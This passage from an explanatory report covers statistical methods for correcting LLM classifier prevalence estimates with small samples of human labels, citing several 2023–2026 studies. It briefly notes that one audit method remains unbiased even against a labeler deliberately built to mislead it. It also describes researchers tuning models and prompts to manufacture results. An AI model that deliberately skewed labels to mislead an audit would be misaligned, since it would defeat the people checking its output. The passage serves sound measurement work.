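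Opus sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference between them. The researchers infer that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. Mistakes unrelated to the preference model's scores would instead shrink any real effect toward zero. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest preference for or against disempowering answers.

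## Correcting estimates with a small sample of human labels

Most studies use human labels only to grade the classifier, and publish the classifier's percentage uncorrected. If people label a random sample of the same corpus, researchers can also use those labels to correct the percentage and to calculate a margin of error that accounts for the classifier's mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for this that makes no assumptions about how the classifier errs. For simple percentages, this method is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians have long used.

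### Adding the average difference

Researchers first label the whole corpus with the classifier. Then people label a random sample, and the researchers add the average difference between the human and classifier labels to the classifier's overall rate:

corrected rate = classifier's rate in the corpus + (human rate in the sample − classifier's rate in the sample)

Suppose the classifier labels 7.5% of a million conversations as housing disputes. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, people find 60 disputes (6%) and the classifier labels 70 (7%). The classifier's rate is one percentage point too high in the sample, so subtracting one point from 7.5% gives a corrected rate of 6.5%. The human labels alone would give 6%, but the classifier labeled a smaller share of the sample than of the full corpus, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too few disputes.

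Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method doesn't need separate estimates of the TPR and FPR. Its margin of error depends mainly on how often people and the classifier disagree:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / sample size + variance of the classifier's labels / corpus size)

If the classifier and the human readers disagree on 2% of a sample of 1,000 conversations, with 15 where only the classifier applied the label and 5 where only the readers did, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.9 points. The human labels alone would give ±1.5. To reach ±0.9 without the classifier, people would have to read about 2,800 conversations.

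If the counts are 40 and 30 instead, 7% of the labels differ. The corrected rate is still 6.5%, but its margin is ±1.6 points, so the researchers would have done slightly better to ignore the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the classifier a weight:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + weight × (classifier's rate in the corpus − classifier's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. Researchers can estimate the best weight from the sample.

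| Labels that differ | Weight | Corrected rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 6.0% | ±1.5 points |
| 2% | 1 | 6.5% | ±0.9 points |
| 2% | 0.78 (tuned) | 6.4% | ±0.8 points |
| 7% | 1 | 6.5% | ±1.6 points |
| 7% | 0.40 (tuned) | 6.2% | ±1.3 points |

Some model labels are poor enough to need a low weight. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as the human judge in 68% of 39,716 comparisons between two chatbots' answers. If both answers win equally often and the model favors neither, giving these labels full weight would make the margin of error about 13% wider than using human labels alone. The paper's remedy is to train a second classifier to predict where the model and human will agree, and to use those predictions to filter the model's labels.

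Estimates for very rare properties are harder to correct. If people and the classifier disagree on one conversation in 2,000, about 61% of random samples of 1,000 contain no disagreements. The formula then gives a margin of error close to zero, as if the classifier never erred. Researchers need a much larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more of the likely cases.

### Two corrected corpora

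Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, applied the method to 17.7 million German tweets. A model sorted them into antagonizing tweets, which insult an opponent or portray one as an enemy, tweets that only criticize, and the rest. Both researchers labeled the same 1,000 random tweets, disagreed on 256, and settled those by discussion. They then corrected the rates for each political camp with that camp's own tweets:

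| Tweets from | Antagonizing, according to the model | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 34.2% | 32.7% (30.2–35.3%) |
| Left-leaning accounts | 28.9% | 28.4% (24.4–32.3%) |
| Right-leaning accounts | 46.2% | 48.8% (44.2–53.4%) |
| Accounts with no assigned leaning | 26.8% | 18.9% (14.4–23.3%) |

The overall rate hardly changed, but the rate for accounts with no assigned leaning fell by almost eight points. A single correction for all tweets would have missed that drop. An interval that accounted only for the sampling of tweets would have been about ±0.02 points, roughly a hundredth as wide as the corrected interval.

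The model's labels for 17.7 million tweets added little precision. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given a margin of about ±2.9 points for the overall rate, compared with ±2.55 after the correction. Labeling about 300 more tweets by hand would have narrowed the margin by the same amount. The true margin may be a little wider than ±2.55, because Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the classifier is independent of the labeled sample, and Pournaki and Olbrich appear to have refined their prompt on the same 1,000 tweets.

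For its monthly series, the paper uses all 1,000 tweets to correct every month. This subtracts the same number from each monthly estimate, so it can't remove a false trend. The paper states that this correction assumes the model's errors stayed constant over the period.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a small language model to look for signs of four problems in 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. They split long logs into segments and reviewed 250 of the 3,850 segments to estimate how often each of the model's labels should have been a different one. They then relabeled the corpus at random with those probabilities. They repeated this 10,000 times, resampling the 250 segments each time, so the intervals around the corrected estimates reflect the small size of the review.

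| Incidents with any sign of | According to the model | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7%) |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%) |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3–10.3%) |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1–4.0%) |

The model treated single instances of drug use as signs of a longer-term problem and confused alcohol with illegal drugs. It also flagged people as homeless because they were staying in a hotel or a hospital.

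The upper end of the interval for substance misuse is probably too low. The reviewers found no missed cases among the 166 segments they checked in which the model had found no sign of misuse, so resampling those segments never produces one. But the model could still be missing misuse in up to about 1.8% of such segments, which would raise the corrected rate by about 1.6 percentage points. The reviewers also saw the model's labels before judging, so the check wasn't blind.

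### Correcting comparisons and trends

Many studies use labels in a regression, for example to find out whether a property becomes more common over time. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. In the running example of *Design-Based Supervised Learning* (2023), a summary by one of the authors, researchers ask whether male politicians are more likely to write xenophobic posts. People label a sample of the texts, and every text then gets an adjusted label:

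- For a text that nobody read, the adjusted label is the prediction.
- For a text that someone read, it is the prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being read.

The regression uses the adjusted labels in place of the human ones. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of being read, and the classifier labels a conversation about a recipe as a housing dispute, predicting 1 when the correct label is 0. If nobody reads the conversation, its adjusted label is 1. If someone reads it, the adjusted label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.01 = −99. A value of −99 makes no sense for one conversation, but the average over the two possibilities is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, the correct label. Over many conversations, the classifier's errors therefore cancel out of the regression, even if they become more common during the study period.

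A corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. In the earlier example, two languages had equal true rates of 2%, but the classifier measured 6.7% and 9.6%. If people label 1,000 conversations in each language, the corrected gap is zero on average, but its margin is ±2.2 points when the classifier's labels serve as the predictions. The human labels alone give a margin of ±1.2 points. Researchers can avoid this loss of precision by training a model on the human labels to make better predictions, which the formula in *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) allows.

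The method requires researchers to know each text's chance of being chosen for human labeling, and every text's chance must be above zero. The chances don't have to be equal, so researchers can label more of the texts that matter most.

### Choosing which items people read

Threadsafe, the audit method from the study of "you" and toxicity, makes extensive use of this freedom. Yue wanted to estimate how toxicity changes with depth in a reply thread. Comments of about average depth have almost no influence on that slope, so it is wasteful to have people label many of them. The method has five steps:

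1. The language model and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small pilot sample, a tenth of the total budget.
3. A statistical model learns from these labels to predict the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the thread.
4. People label four more batches. Comments are more likely to enter a batch if they have more influence on the slope and if their label is harder to predict. The statistical model learns from each batch before the next.
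5. The final estimate combines the predictions for all comments with a correction from the labeled ones, each weighted by one over its chance of selection.

If two comments have equal influence, one with a 50% predicted chance of being toxic is about five times as likely to be selected as one with a 1% chance. Because the selection chances are known, the estimated slope is unbiased whatever labels the labeler produces. Yue proves that this holds even for a labeler that has access to the human labels and is designed to mislead the audit.

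Yue tested the method with simulated audits of seven fully labeled collections. A 95% interval should contain the slope of the human labels in 95% of audits. The table gives this share, called coverage, averaged over many combinations of labeler, collection and trend. The lowest result is in brackets.

| Method | Coverage with 250 human labels | Coverage with 1,000–8,000 | Width of Threadsafe's intervals relative to this method's |
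|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% (92%) | 94.9% (92%) | – |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93.1% (79%) | 94.4% (87%) | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% (55%) | 93.8% (68%) | 0.63 |
| Human labels of a random sample alone | 90.3% (59%) | 94.2% (80%) | 0.51 |

A method that gives an interval half as wide needs only about a quarter as many human labels to reach the same precision. The other methods did worst with trends that depend heavily on a few comments, such as those in very short threads, because a small random sample rarely contains those comments.

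One common shortcut uses a random sample of human labels to convert each of the classifier's scores into a probability, then adds up the probabilities for all comments. It failed badly for trends. Its intervals contained the human value in 21% of audits with 250 labels and in only 5% with 8,000, because the extra labels narrowed the interval around a wrong value.

Threadsafe still requires people to read a lot of comments. For the news comments, the typical margin on the slope was ±1.34 points per level with 250 labels, ±0.54 with 1,000 and ±0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are enough to reject Haiku's slope of +0.93, but even 8,000 can't distinguish the slight fall in the human labels (−0.12) from no trend. Using one rater per comment instead of a settled majority label widens the intervals by about half. Yue also notes that the readers see more toxic comments than they would in a random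 sample. This would be a serious drawback in a study of suicidal or abusive conversations.

Other designs let researchers stop labeling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used three cheap models to estimate the share of news headlines that contain misinformation, which was 55%. Reaching a margin of about ±5 points took 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best competing method. A fixed random sample of about 380 human labels would give the same margin without any model. The adaptive method requires more labels because it lets researchers check the result continually and stop at any time.

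### Asking the same model again

Because human labels are expensive, researchers sometimes have a model label each text several times. Relins and Birks ran their model five times and counted evidence as strong if at least three runs labeled it strong and at most one found no evidence. For substance misuse, the reviewers still rejected 18 of 34 strong labels. Repeated runs can expose uncertain labels but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

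The same problem affects latent-class models, which estimate a labeler's error rates without human labels. They treat the true label as unknown and infer the error rates from how often repeated labels agree. The standard version assumes that errors in different runs are independent, so if a classifier mislabels the tenant's letter as office work in all ten runs, the latent-class model gives that label a probability close to 1.

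Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this assumption with seven models that judged whether an answer matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under three different prompts, which gave 52,500 judgments. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item, N judgments contain as much information as this many independent ones:

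N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

In the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million judgments give no more information than two independent ones.

Zhang and Martinez then fitted the standard latent-class model in 42 settings (seven models, three prompts and two test sets). In every setting, the 95% interval for the false positive rate did not contain the rate calculated from human labels, and the model underestimated the total error rate. They propose a version with an extra parameter for the correlation, which raised coverage to 90% on the balanced test set. This version needs at least five judgments per item, and its results depend on the assumed form of the correlation. They note that methods based on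 a random sample of human labels require fewer assumptions when such a sample is available and only an overall rate is needed.

### Choosing the model and prompt that give the wanted result

Researchers who label texts with a model also have to choose the model and word the prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these choices matter. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

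A researcher could usually get the result they wanted by choosing the right model and prompt. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed one. A researcher could also hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reverse one in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, they could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

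Honest researchers also reached wrong conclusions. The risk of doing so was about 31% with the best models, averaged over two kinds of error. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed or reversed the difference in 36% of the cases where the human labels showed one. With the smallest models, the risk was about 50%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but Yue's results with Claude Haiku 5.5 suggest that the problem remains.

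Correcting estimates with human labels removes most of the incentive to try several prompts and publish the most favorable result. Suppose a model labels 5%, 7.5% or 11% of a corpus as housing disputes, depending on which of three reasonable prompts it is given. After correction with the same random sample of human labels, all three estimates should end up near the rate that people find, and the choice of prompt mainly affects the margin of error. A company could still choose a convenient definition for the human labelers. Baumann and colleagues recommend committing to a model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

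In one study, uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels produced false findings in 30% to 38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced this share, but raised the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, analyzing 1,000 human labels and discarding the model's labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, with a risk of about 20%. The datasets contained at most 10,000 texts each, which limits how much the model's labels can add. A study of a million conversations might gain more from the model's labels if its classifier is accurate.

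### Human labels for private conversations

These methods need human labels from the corpus itself, and privacy rules restrict such labeling. In economics, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers can't draw valid conclusions from model labels without combining them with other data. In the 2024 version, they state more bluntly that researchers who can't collect such data shouldn't use the model for measurement at all.

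The most reliable solution is for a few authorized people to read a random sample of the private corpus. Dobi and colleagues work this way at Pinterest, where a new metric has to come close enough to the majority vote of three human labels before its launch. Reading 1,000 of a million conversations exposes 0.1% of them and takes about 50 hours at three minutes each. The readers need to share only the counts of the two kinds of disagreement. However, the company can no longer promise users that nobody will read their messages. Employees would also be judging conversations with their own company's product, so they should label without knowing which result the company hopes for.

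The police study shows that outsiders can sometimes read the logs. Before the logs left the force, a tool blacked out every word that wasn't on an approved list, which removed 6.9% of all words. The researchers then worked in a secure university environment with a model that ran locally. Blacking out words may hide evidence, in which case the model and the reviewers would miss the same cases and the correction wouldn't account for them.

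Human labels on conversations that users agree to share give a valid correction for those users. To apply it to everyone, researchers must assume that the classifier errs equally often on unshared conversations. Suppose it overcounts a topic by one percentage point in the 80% of conversations that users would share, and by four points in the rest. The correct adjustment is 1.6 points, but an adjustment based on shared conversations would be only one point. Reading more shared conversations doesn't reduce the remaining 0.6-point error. Weighting can't remove it either, because conversations from users who never consent have no chance of being read.

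Using a stand-in corpus doesn't compromise users' privacy, but it relies on the transfer assumption. If that assumption fails, the correction can increase the error, as it did for the work classifier that wrongly labeled image prompts as work. The margin of error would look the same as for a valid correction, so readers couldn't detect the problem from the published result.

Paid online workers could label public or donated conversations, but some may use a language model to do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% of workers on one platform used a language model for a summarizing task. Asking workers not to use one and making copying harder cut that share by about half. Fewer workers may use one for labeling, since choosing a label takes less effort than writing a summary, but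 chatbots are also much more common now. If 30% of the "human" labels came from a model that makes the same mistakes as the classifier, a true overcount of one percentage point would look like 0.7 points.

### Which conversation studies apply a correction

The main studies of real chatbot conversations, including OpenAI's usage study, the disempowerment study and the one by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, appear to report their classifiers' percentages without correcting them for labeling errors.

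Corrections are easier to find in tests of chatbots, where the texts aren't private. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used model judges to measure how often 17 chatbots endorse authoritarian views. It corrected the rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula, and its intervals include the uncertainty in the judges' error rates. When DeepSeek V3.2 gave open answers to survey statements, the corrected rate was 16.7%, with an interval from 7.4% to 35.7%. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference to correct for the mistakes of a program that extracts chatbots' answers from their replies.

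Roy Chowdhury and Garimella are in the best position to correct their results, because they labeled conversations from the corpus they were studying. Their classifier for work, coursework and personal use agreed with the human labels on 88% of 194 conversations. A correction based on those labels would have a margin of error of up to about ±5 percentage points for all four countries together and ±10 for a single country. The single-country margin is more than half of India's measured work share of 18.5%, so the correction would mainly show how uncertain the differences between countries are.

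A small sample of human labels is enough to correct estimates of large changes. OpenAI's classifier measured a 20-point rise in the share of non-work messages between June 2024 and June 2025. If the classifier and human readers disagree on about 9% of messages, as they did on WildChat, labeling 100 random messages from each month by hand would give the corrected rise a margin of error of about ±8 points, though someone would need permission to read those 200 messages.
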